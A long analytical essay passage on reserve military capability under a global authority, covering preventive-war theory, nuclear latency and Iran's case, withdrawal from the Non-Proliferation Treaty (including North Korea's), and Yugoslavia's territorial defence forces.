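Unlike a fire policy, a reserve can change the chance of the event it insures against. If the authority behaves better because members can leave, the chance of abuse might fall from 10 percent to 8 percent. For a member that could never have left safely without the reserve, the expected loss would then be 10 without it and 0.08 × 100 × 0.5 = 4 with it, so the benefit would rise from 5 to 6. Other members would also benefit from the authority's better behaviour, even if they had no reserves.

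But other members share the risks. If the reserve is a laboratory with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would inflict a loss of 5,000 on the rest of the world, the expected loss to outsiders is 5. The member leaves that loss out of its own calculation, so it may rationally want a reserve that the others are right to refuse. The two judgements are much less likely to conflict when the reserve can do little harm beyond the member's borders.

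### Leaving for the wrong reasons

These calculations apply whether or not the departing member has a good cause. A fixed penalty for leaving, such as the loss of trade privileges for some years, would partly remedy this. If the penalty is a loss of 20, a member will still leave to avoid a loss of 100 from abuse, but not to avoid a loss of 5 from a decision it dislikes. The penalty works like Fearon's costly signals, since only a member with a serious grievance is willing to accept it. An abusive authority would try to raise the penalty, so a member might also need some protection against that.

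A more troubling objection is that weapons protect governments, which may be abusive. An army that can keep out a tyrannical authority can also stop a decent one from intervening to end a massacre. In the long civil wars that Fearon studied, the minority often needed protection from its own national government, and people living under a member of a global authority could need the same protection.

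Defenders of retained capability can answer that people should be able to leave a member, just as members should be able to leave the authority. If a persecuted minority could move freely to other members, its rulers would lose workers and taxpayers, much as harsh princes risked losing merchants. But the ability to move depends on wealth, as Hirschman notes. He writes that unequal access to exit in the United States, made worse by racial discrimination, helped to ruin parts of the big cities. Farmers tied to their land would be especially hard to protect in this way. The reply therefore does not fully answer the original objection, which is strongest against reserves able to stop even a limited rescue.

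### Could the reserve bring on an attack?

The same theory that explains why a member distrusts the authority also explains why the authority might attack the member. In Fearon's account, a declining state that does not fear a future invasion may still start a preventive war because it fears the terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. So an authority that saw a member close to acquiring a new weapon might attack to avoid years of bargaining under threat, even if it did not expect the member to use the weapon.

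In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) apply this reasoning to the spread of new military technologies. In their model, when one side already has the technology, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. These conditions would all hold if a member were clearly about to acquire a lasting equivalent of the authority's main weapon, but not if it were only adding a few infantry brigades.

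Much then depends on whether the authority can see military investments. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such investments, which governments choose to make. In their model, when everyone can see an investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals can react. The rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone.

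Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. He and Debs illustrate the theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. A simple example suggests one reason for the result. Suppose an authority sees a 20 percent chance that a laboratory is secretly building a weapon that would do the authority 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 20, so the authority will wait if attacking would do it 30 units of harm. If better aircraft reduce that figure to 10, it will attack, and in four out of five such cases the laboratory will not have been building a weapon.

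Giving inspectors full access is the obvious way to protect an innocent member, but it can defeat much of the reserve's purpose. If the member plans to build a weapon only after the authority turns abusive, inspectors will see the work start. The authority can then strike unless the member's breakout time is shorter than the authority's response time. An open reserve gives better protection if it already works on the day the member joins, as a trained territorial army does.

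Members can also reduce the danger by keeping their reserves fixed. The theory of preventive war concerns changes in power, so a modest capability that everyone has counted and that does not grow gives the authority little reason to strike early. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain by limiting its own strength or transferring some of it to a rival, and that European states once allowed each other compensating territorial gains for a similar reason. It is unclear how often fear of a shift in power is enough to cause a war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one, but he thinks that in 1914 such fears mainly made Germany more willing to run risks. Israel's attack on Osirak shows that governments sometimes do strike unfinished programmes, but one case is weak evidence of how likely such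 strikes are.

The theory also counts against complete disarmament, because disarmament is a large and rapid shift in power. A member that expects to be helpless in five years and doubts the authority's word has a reason to leave or fight this year. If a war would again destroy a fifth of the prize, the member would fight if it expected its chances of winning to fall from 40 percent to 10 percent, but not if it expected them to fall only to 25 percent. A fixed reserve that kept the member's chances at 25 percent would therefore make an early break less likely, as long as the authority's power did not grow so fast that the reserve soon became useless.

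## Does nuclear latency protect the states that have it?

In theory, an unfinished weapon can deter an attack or provoke one. Nuclear latency offers some evidence about which happens, because many states have had it for decades and some had dangerous enemies. In a 2024 talk hosted by UCLA, Fuhrmann said he and his collaborators had found about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries.

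### What makes a state latent

A state that wants a bomb needs fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and a missile or aircraft to carry the device. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* treats getting the material as by far the hardest step. A country can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing) or raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent (enrichment). Reprocessing and enrichment plants also have civilian uses. Reactors alone give a country little latency, because the plutonium stays in the used fuel until someone separates it.

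The plants take a long time to master. Countries have needed about six years on average to show that a process works and ten to make significant quantities. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most recent programmes use for enrichment, and only seven succeeded. Iran needed 21 years to build a large plant. A state with a working plant has therefore finished the slowest part of making a bomb before it decides whether to make one.

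Stocks of enriched uranium shorten the time a state needs to make the material for a bomb. In natural uranium, every kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kilograms of other uranium. At 60 percent enrichment that falls to two-thirds of a kilogram, and at 90 percent to about a tenth. By the usual measure of enrichment work, going from 60 to 90 percent takes roughly 1 percent of the effort of going from natural uranium to 90 percent. Centrifuges that would need a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium could make it from a 60 percent stock in several days, plus any time needed to rearrange them.

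If building the device then takes another six months, the stock has cut the breakout time from eighteen months to a little over six. A larger stock would allow more bombs but would not produce the first one much sooner. The country would have to work on the device in advance to do that, and it could hardly present this work as civilian.

Outsiders can disagree about a country's breakout time even when it accepts inspections. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Some other analysts have suggested two years, and others less than six months.

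### How an unbuilt bomb could deter

The mildest threat a latent state can make is to build nuclear weapons. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Most governments dislike new nuclear powers, so such a threat can have some deterrent effect even though acting on it would kill nobody. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation.

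A state can also threaten to build a bomb after being attacked and use it on the attacker. He calls this deterrence by delayed attack. In 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that if anyone attacked his country, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. Yugoslavia then had reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade.

Enemies may also hold back if they are unsure whether the state already has a bomb. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated an even chance that North Korea had one or two bombs. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, suggests that this doubt may have influenced American officials who were considering military action in 1994.

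The main weakness of these threats is delay. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme meant to produce a bomb by the following April, but the American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait by the end of February. In his talk, Fuhrmann said that for latency to help against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003, the country would probably have to be within days of a bomb. Delay matters a great deal for a member that fears occupation by a global authority, because a government that has already fallen cannot retaliate.

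Carrying out the threats would also hurt the state, since a state that arms can expect sanctions and strained alliances, and the threats may provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore thinks that latency works only if the state has an operating plant for fissile material, its rivals know about the plant, and the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody had reason to think that Japan would build a bomb in response.

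The state should also show restraint, which means convincing others that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. A rival that expects it to build a bomb anyway has little to lose by attacking. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained when the leaders are committed to building a bomb and the work is a high national priority with broad support at home. But restraint has a drawback, because an attacker that is sure the state has no bomb can also be sure of having some time before the state could build one.

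### What changed when states became latent

Fuhrmann (2024) tests the theory statistically in *Reaping Rewards*. He treats the onset of latency like the drug in a medical trial and looks for later changes in fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments.

One of these tests, which he described in his talk, covers pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a pair after one rival becomes latent with the change over the same years in comparable pairs where this did not happen. If similarity rose by 6 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, the estimated effect of latency would be 5 points.

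When the newly latent state showed restraint, the rivals' policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, their policies became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

Fuhrmann gave only the direction of the effect for the other outcomes. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to arm. Those allied with the United States also received more American troops after a short delay. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack and arms races.

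These results give latency some support, but similar voting at the United Nations is very different from safety against invasion. Governments also choose whether to show restraint, and may choose it because relations with a rival are already improving. Matching similar pairs corrects only for differences that a researcher can measure. Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies. He coded what the latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believe it is doing, and even officials of the same government may disagree about that.

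Mehta and Whitlark (2017), however, used their own data on military and bargaining outcomes in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* and found that latency invites coercion without producing deterrence. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, argue that latency creates uncertainty about a state's intentions, which may help explain why other states react with hostility. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, grants in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) that countries close to a weapon seem to gain some deterrence, though he finds the concept of latency slippery.

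Fuhrmann objects that studies of latency in general can miss the conditions under which it works. If, for example, two-thirds of latent states showed restraint and gained 10 percent, while the other third raced for a bomb and lost 20 percent, the average effect would be zero. But a government deciding whether to keep a reserve cannot choose how its enemies will interpret it, so the average may be a better guide than the favourable cases.

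### Can a state be too close to a bomb?

A latent state may want concessions as well as safety. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that states which use the threat of a bomb to bargain with Washington do best at a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with hardly any technology cannot make the threat believable, while one that can already produce and weaponise fissile material has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop.

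Some invented numbers illustrate the point. Let *r* be the chance that the state builds a bomb if Washington refuses its demand, and *g* the chance that it builds one even if Washington agrees. A concession reduces the risk by *r* − *g*. For a beginner, this might be 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, which is hardly worth a concession. For a state with a working plant, it might be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. For a state with an almost finished bomb, it might be only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, because Washington no longer believes the state's promise.

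Fuhrmann thinks that being closer to a bomb is generally better, and that a state can still reassure others by accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives. He and Volpe agree that a state's promise not to build a bomb matters as much as its threat to build one, but they differ over how long the state can keep that promise believable. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, observes that some states won concessions from superpowers with such threats and promises, and that many others failed.

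### Attacks on unfinished programmes

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps identified eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which countries seriously considered preventive attacks on an adversary's nuclear plants. The best known is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made several bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq spent the following decade trying hard to build a bomb. It stopped only after it lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to accept intrusive inspections.

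In 2007 Israel bombed a site at al Kibar in Syria. Israeli officials were confident that it was the country's only important site for building a bomb, so a single raid could remove the whole danger. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 could yet make fissile material in quantity when attacked. These attacks therefore show how vulnerable a state can be on its way to latency, but they are weaker evidence about a state that has reached it.

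Fuhrmann expected states with working enrichment or reprocessing plants to be safer. Their facilities are usually spread over several places, they can move centrifuges and hide material, and an attacker may fear releasing radioactivity. One of his examples was Iran, whose enrichment plant at Fordow was about 300 feet below a mountain. In April 2025 he judged that Iran was well placed technically, but that its latent deterrent was weakened because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb.

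### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had access to the declared sites until the bombing, said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

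Israel and the United States attacked a latent capability without waiting for proof that Iran had decided to use it. Fuhrmann's theory can explain this, because a restrained programme protects a state only if others see it as restrained, and enrichment to 60 percent looked alarming. But if every failure can be blamed on poor reassurance, the theory is hard to refute and is little help to a state whose enemies are determined to distrust it.

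A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that President Trump said he launched it partly to stop Iran from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon, and that Iran's case for building one may be growing. Mehta and Whitlark predicted in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them. Their prediction has proved correct, although they made it when Iran was still bound by the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018.

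The attacks did not remove all of Iran's latency, and they left outsiders knowing much less about it. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that by September the IAEA could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that most of the stockpile is believed to be underground at Isfahan.

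Iran may also have another enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan the day before the bombing began in 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that satellite images from the summer of 2026 showed repairs at two other sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz.

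Iran can still bargain with what remains of its nuclear programme. A memorandum in June 2026 called for it at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), but the arrangement soon collapsed. In November the broadcaster Al Arabiya reported that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 percent, according to Kommersant's *США и Иран близки к сделке о снижении уровня обогащения урана* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Even a good settlement would mostly lift sanctions and a blockade that the nuclear programme helped bring about.

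The attackers are also in a difficult position, because inspectors could count the uranium before June 2025 and now cannot. An authority that bombed a member's declared plant might likewise lose track of a stock it had been able to monitor, and have to search for it.

### Allies that keep their options open

Japan and Germany have large plants of the same general kind, and nobody has bombed them. Both are allies of the United States, and few people think either is rushing to build a bomb. Their latency can deter adversaries, and it also gives Washington a reason to keep protecting them.

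Both purposes are fairly explicit in Japan's case. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said its latency had "very great defensive deterrent functions". As vice president, Joe Biden used it on Japan's behalf, telling the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing did not help to restrain North Korea. The same hint works on Washington only if it dislikes the idea of a Japanese bomb. Fuhrmann noted in 2025 that President Trump had previously endorsed one, and that the hint would no longer work if this became policy.

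To secure American protection during the Cold War, West Germany also suggested that it might acquire nuclear weapons. Spain was similarly direct in 1973, before it joined NATO, when it gave Henry Kissinger a study showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann finds that American troop numbers rise after allies become latent, which suggests that such hints often work.

Doubts about American protection revived the subject in 2025. Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection but did not call for a German bomb. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should "reach for opportunities related to nuclear weapons". Fuhrmann thought Poland's prospects of gaining leverage from latency were bleak because it had no enrichment or reprocessing.

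South Korea falls between these cases. Its leaders have openly discussed the nuclear option, but its work on enrichment and reprocessing has been limited to the laboratory. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to warn Seoul that the whole security relationship was at stake, and South Korea gave up the purchase. But in a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Plants of any size would move the country much closer to Japan's position.

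Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to benefit from latency. That is probably right, but all three are also protected by the United States and its nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency.

The allies' hints resemble Hirschman's account of how the option of exit strengthens voice, since an ally that could defend itself can ask for better treatment. However, the United States threatened to stop protecting South Korea, not to occupy it. A global authority that refused to let a member leave would be threatening to keep it in by force.

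### What would a departing member face?

None of these states was using latency to leave an authority that claimed the right to govern it. Iran wanted to deter its enemies from attacking, while the allies wanted to keep their protector committed to them. A departing member would easily meet Fuhrmann's condition of high stakes, because its independence would be in question, but it would have a much harder time showing restraint. North Korea tested a bomb after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments would remember that if a member with an enrichment plant left a world authority.

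The member would also have less time than most latent states have had, since the authority's inspectors would already be inside the plant. While they stayed, the member could hardly pretend to have a secret bomb. If it expelled them, doubt about whether it had one would grow quickly, as it has with Iran, but so would the pressure to attack it.

Latency might protect its owner better in a world without finished nuclear weapons, where even one new bomb could make a great difference. In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He expected this ability to deter aggression much as the weapons had. Waltz, like Schelling, expected a race to rearm instead. Fuhrmann sees some reason to believe that latent states could still deter one another in such a world, though nobody has been able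 to test this. Latency would protect a departing member in this way only if the authority had given up its own bombs. If the authority kept a few, only the member would have to build a weapon first.

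## May a state leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with what it built inside?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the world's closest thing to a working compromise between a monopoly of force and retained national capability. It entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations (2026). Five of them may keep nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. The other parties may not have nuclear weapons, but they may own much of the machinery for making them and may leave the treaty.

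### How a member can become latent within the rules

Article II of the treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids members other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect the ban, and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events were.

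The drafters took most of this clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. They added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons (Nielsen and Simpson 2004). The additions give the Council something to discuss, but the words "if it decides" leave the judgement with the departing state. The article has no rule for what happens if nobody else finds that state's reasons convincing.

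Suppose a member with several power reactors builds an enrichment plant to fuel them. It declares the plant, and IAEA inspectors check that no uranium goes missing. The treaty sets no limit on the size of the plant, the level of enrichment or the stock of material. In *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the Vienna Group of Ten (now eleven countries, none with nuclear weapons) asks governments to keep their stocks of separated plutonium to a minimum, but the request isn't binding. After ten years the member has a working plant, a stockpile and a few hundred experienced engineers, all without breaking any rule.

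It then gives notice. The standard inspection agreement lasts only as long as a state belongs to the treaty, so after three months the inspectors lose their right to be there and the state is no longer bound by its promise not to build a bomb. If it keeps the rules until the day it leaves, other governments have a warning time of

*N* + *B*,

where *N* is the notice period and *B* is the breakout time, counted from the day of departure. With three months' notice and a six-month breakout, they have nine months. If the state could finish a bomb in one month, they would have four, and most of that would be the notice period. Longer notice would give them more time to persuade the state to stay, but also more time to bomb the plant, so a member that fears attack has a reason to give as little notice as it can.

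Governments disagree about whether the right to nuclear energy in Article IV covers enrichment. At the 2026 Review Conference, Britain denied that the treaty gives members a standalone right to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Iran has long insisted that the right to nuclear energy includes these technologies. Practice supports Iran on the narrow point that enrichment is not in itself a breach, since Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as members in good standing.

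### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors, which never arrived. It was already building a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon, and it later built a plant for separating plutonium. New members are supposed to conclude an inspection agreement within eighteen months, but North Korea took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two waste sites.

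North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and accusing the inspectors of bias. In June, after talks with the Americans, it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The notice period had given the two sides time to reach a settlement that kept the plutonium plant shut for eight years. The episode also showed that a poor and isolated country could win concessions by threatening to leave with a half-finished bomb programme.

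The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea claimed that its 1993 notice still counted, so it did not need to give any more. In February the IAEA's board reported to the Security Council that the agency could no longer verify what had happened to the country's nuclear material. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action.

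North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions on its arms trade, its nuclear and missile programmes, and its imports of luxury goods. Five more tests followed, the last in September 2017. By then the Council had banned most of the country's exports. So the heavy penalties came in response to the weapons, several years after the withdrawal.

The other parties to the treaty have never settled whether North Korea left. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that they do not recognise its withdrawal as valid under Article X. But they have not agreed on what follows from that. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate, which meant the parties did not have to decide whether the country was still a member.

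North Korea's plutonium probably helped protect it while it was leaving the treaty, but so did its large army, its powerful neighbour China, and thousands of guns near the border with South Korea, many of them within range of Seoul. When American officials considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, they had to reckon with a war that might kill hundreds of thousands of people. This matters for the argument about retained capability because North Korea would have had those conventional forces without a nuclear programme. Its nuclear plants gave it a reason to leave, but its conventional forces made it dangerous to stop.

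North Korea was already in breach of its inspection agreement in 1993, so it is not a clear example of a state that lawfully built the capacity to make nuclear weapons and then left the treaty. If it had let the inspectors in on time, they might have detected the missing plutonium years earlier. The case therefore illustrates the problem of slow inspection as much as the right of exit.

The departure has harmed other countries too. South Korea and Japan now live within range of North Korean nuclear missiles, and American officials said that North Korea helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Much of the harm from sanctions has fallen on ordinary North Koreans, who had no say in the decision to leave. The government presumably left to secure its own survival, and it remains in power.

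### Iran's threat to follow

Iranian officials have hinted at leaving the treaty since the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites has brought withdrawal closer to becoming law. On 20 September 2026 the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that members of parliament had submitted a bill to withdraw. Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider a proposal to withdraw, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026).

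The argument intensified in November. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power, even though the American midterm results seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the moment. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), another member of parliament questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the attacks. The country's leaders had not yet decided whether to withdraw, but on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliamentary committee on national security, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once they chose to do so, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports.

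Iran would find the wording of Article X easier to satisfy than North Korea did. An attack on inspected nuclear plants is clearly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject, and Israel, one of the two attackers, has never joined the treaty. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement the day before the bombing began in 2025, so many governments would conclude that Iran was leaving to escape the consequences of that breach.

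Withdrawal might have less practical effect than legal effect. Iran already keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites, so it would mainly give up its formal duty to let them back in and its promise not to build a bomb. It would also give its enemies their best argument yet for attacking again. A threat to leave is useful in negotiations only while Iran stays, which may be why the leadership has let the bills wait.

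### What could a departing state be made to leave behind?

The Vienna Group accepts that states have a right to withdraw, and asks other governments to address the legitimate security needs of a state that wants to leave. But it also proposes that countries selling nuclear equipment write contracts requiring the buyer to dismantle or return the equipment if it leaves the treaty. This could deprive a departing state of an imported reactor, but not of what its engineers have learned or of equipment it built itself, such as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon or Iran's centrifuges.

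A state that has decided to leave is also unlikely to let the supplier in to remove what it supplied. The clause would still be worth having, because a refusal would be an open breach of contract. As with the ban on national uranium mines in the 1946 plan, other governments could respond without first proving that the state was planning to build a bomb.

The group also wants inspections to continue after withdrawal. Everything a state acquired for peaceful purposes as a member would stay under IAEA safeguards, or under "fallback" safeguards attached to the particular items. This seems the fairest of the proposals, because a state that left for honest reasons could keep its power stations running, though not in secret. It would still lose some of the protection that latency gives, since inspectors would see a breakout begin. Inspectors would also need access, which they did not have in North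 Korea.

Under another of the group's principles, a departing state would remain liable for breaches it committed as a member. North Korea would still have had to account for its missing plutonium after withdrawing. The principle adds little to ordinary international law, but it removes one bad reason for leaving, which is to escape liability for past breaches.

A third kind of proposal concerns the Security Council. In 2009 the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wanted it to decide the consequences in advance. If the IAEA had found a state in breach and the state then withdrew, the Council would automatically treat this as a threat to peace, and inspections would continue. Once a withdrawal was under way, a permanent member could veto action against a friendly state, but a rule adopted beforehand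 would apply unless the Council voted to lift it. The permanent members have so far not agreed to such a rule, which they would have to accept before knowing which friendly states it might affect.

Multilateral fuel supply would address the problem earlier by giving states less reason to build enrichment plants. In 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting all production of bomb-usable material under multilateral control, which would have revived part of the 1946 plan. Governments have built something much smaller. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor, for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk. Neither scheme requires customers to give up enrichment, so a state can use either and still develop a latent weapons capability.

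Under a stricter scheme, only international plants would enrich uranium, so a member that left would have reactors but no quick route to a bomb. Members would also depend on other countries for fuel, and those countries might cut off a member that left. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment company with a plant in France, but after the revolution of 1979 Iran never received any enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason for having their own plant.

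### The objection from states without the bomb

Many non-aligned states have resisted conditions on withdrawal, arguing that Article X describes it as an exercise of national sovereignty. They agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under a treaty that allowed them to leave and, in Article VI, committed its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than half a century later, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty still have their weapons. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, so giving the Council a stronger role in withdrawals would let them judge whether other states may leave the treaty.

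Disputes over peaceful technology have made the suspicion worse. At the 2026 conference, Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting access to nuclear energy be justified under the treaty and regularly reviewed by the parties. China objected to excessive restrictions on exports. Canada replied that export controls are one way members carry out their duty to prevent the spread of weapons.

The objection is strong against new powers for the Council, especially if a permanent member had bombed the departing state, but weaker against continued inspection of imported equipment. The buyer promised to use the equipment peacefully, and its neighbours also rely on that promise, so the failure of the five to disarm does not obviously release it. The demand for continued inspection also comes from the Vienna Group, whose members have no nuclear weapons. However, most of them are allies of the United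 States, and they may be more willing to restrict a right of exit because they do not expect to need it.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties had a chance to discuss withdrawal at the review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. An early draft of the final document contained a passage on it, and the chair of one committee invited comments. The first five countries to speak at that meeting spoke instead about topics such as reactors, export controls and the war in Ukraine.

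The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives as a main reason a dispute over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The article also reports that the five nuclear powers, despite their differences, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

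The last draft also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected, which angered Japan and South Korea. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, would therefore have gone unmentioned even if the conference had succeeded. A common position on withdrawal would have made it harder for the next state to leave on its own terms, even though the final document could not have amended Article X.

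Some diplomats and experts had argued beforehand that the treaty works from day to day without such documents. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) calls this view complacent, because a treaty depends on its members' continuing acceptance as well as on its wording. He is probably right about withdrawal, because the wording leaves so much to the departing state. The next review conference is due in 2031. A state that gave notice the day after the last one closed would have been free to leave by late August 2026, and the treaty would not have required it to give up its centrifuges.

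## What did Yugoslavia's republican forces change in 1990 and 1991?

Slovenia left Yugoslavia in 1991 after ten days of fighting. It had an armed force under its own command, which the federal army had tried to disarm the year before. Croatia declared independence on the same day as Slovenia, but the federal army had already emptied its republican arsenals, and its war lasted, on and off, until 1995. Bosnia, also largely disarmed, followed in 1992 and suffered the most. These outcomes fit the case for retained capability well, but the three republics also differed in how many Serbs lived in them and in how badly the leaders in Belgrade wanted to keep them.

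### Two forces in one federation

Derdzinski (1998), in *Vojnik i Narod*, uses the political scientist James Gow's division of the Yugoslav People's Army's history into three periods. The army was conventional until 1948 and then closer to a territorial militia. From 1969 it was half of a two-part system, the other half being a Territorial Defence in each republic.

Yugoslavia passed a new defence law in 1969 in response to the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before. It had broken with Stalin in 1948 and belonged to neither bloc, and its leaders doubted that its regular army could stop a surprise attack by a much larger country. They also remembered that Tito's Partisans had tied down German divisions in the Second World War, so the law prepared the whole population to keep fighting after an invader had broken through.

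Most members of the Territorial Defence were reservists who had done their military service in the federal army. Municipalities, factories and other enterprises raised more than 2,000 local units. The units had rifles, machine guns, mortars and a few anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons, many of them cast-offs from the federal army. The republics and municipalities paid for the Territorial Defence on top of their contributions to the federal army. Svete (2012), in *Manevrska struktura Narodne zaščite med strateškim konceptom in taktično realizacijo*, describes these forces as, in effect, municipal armies.

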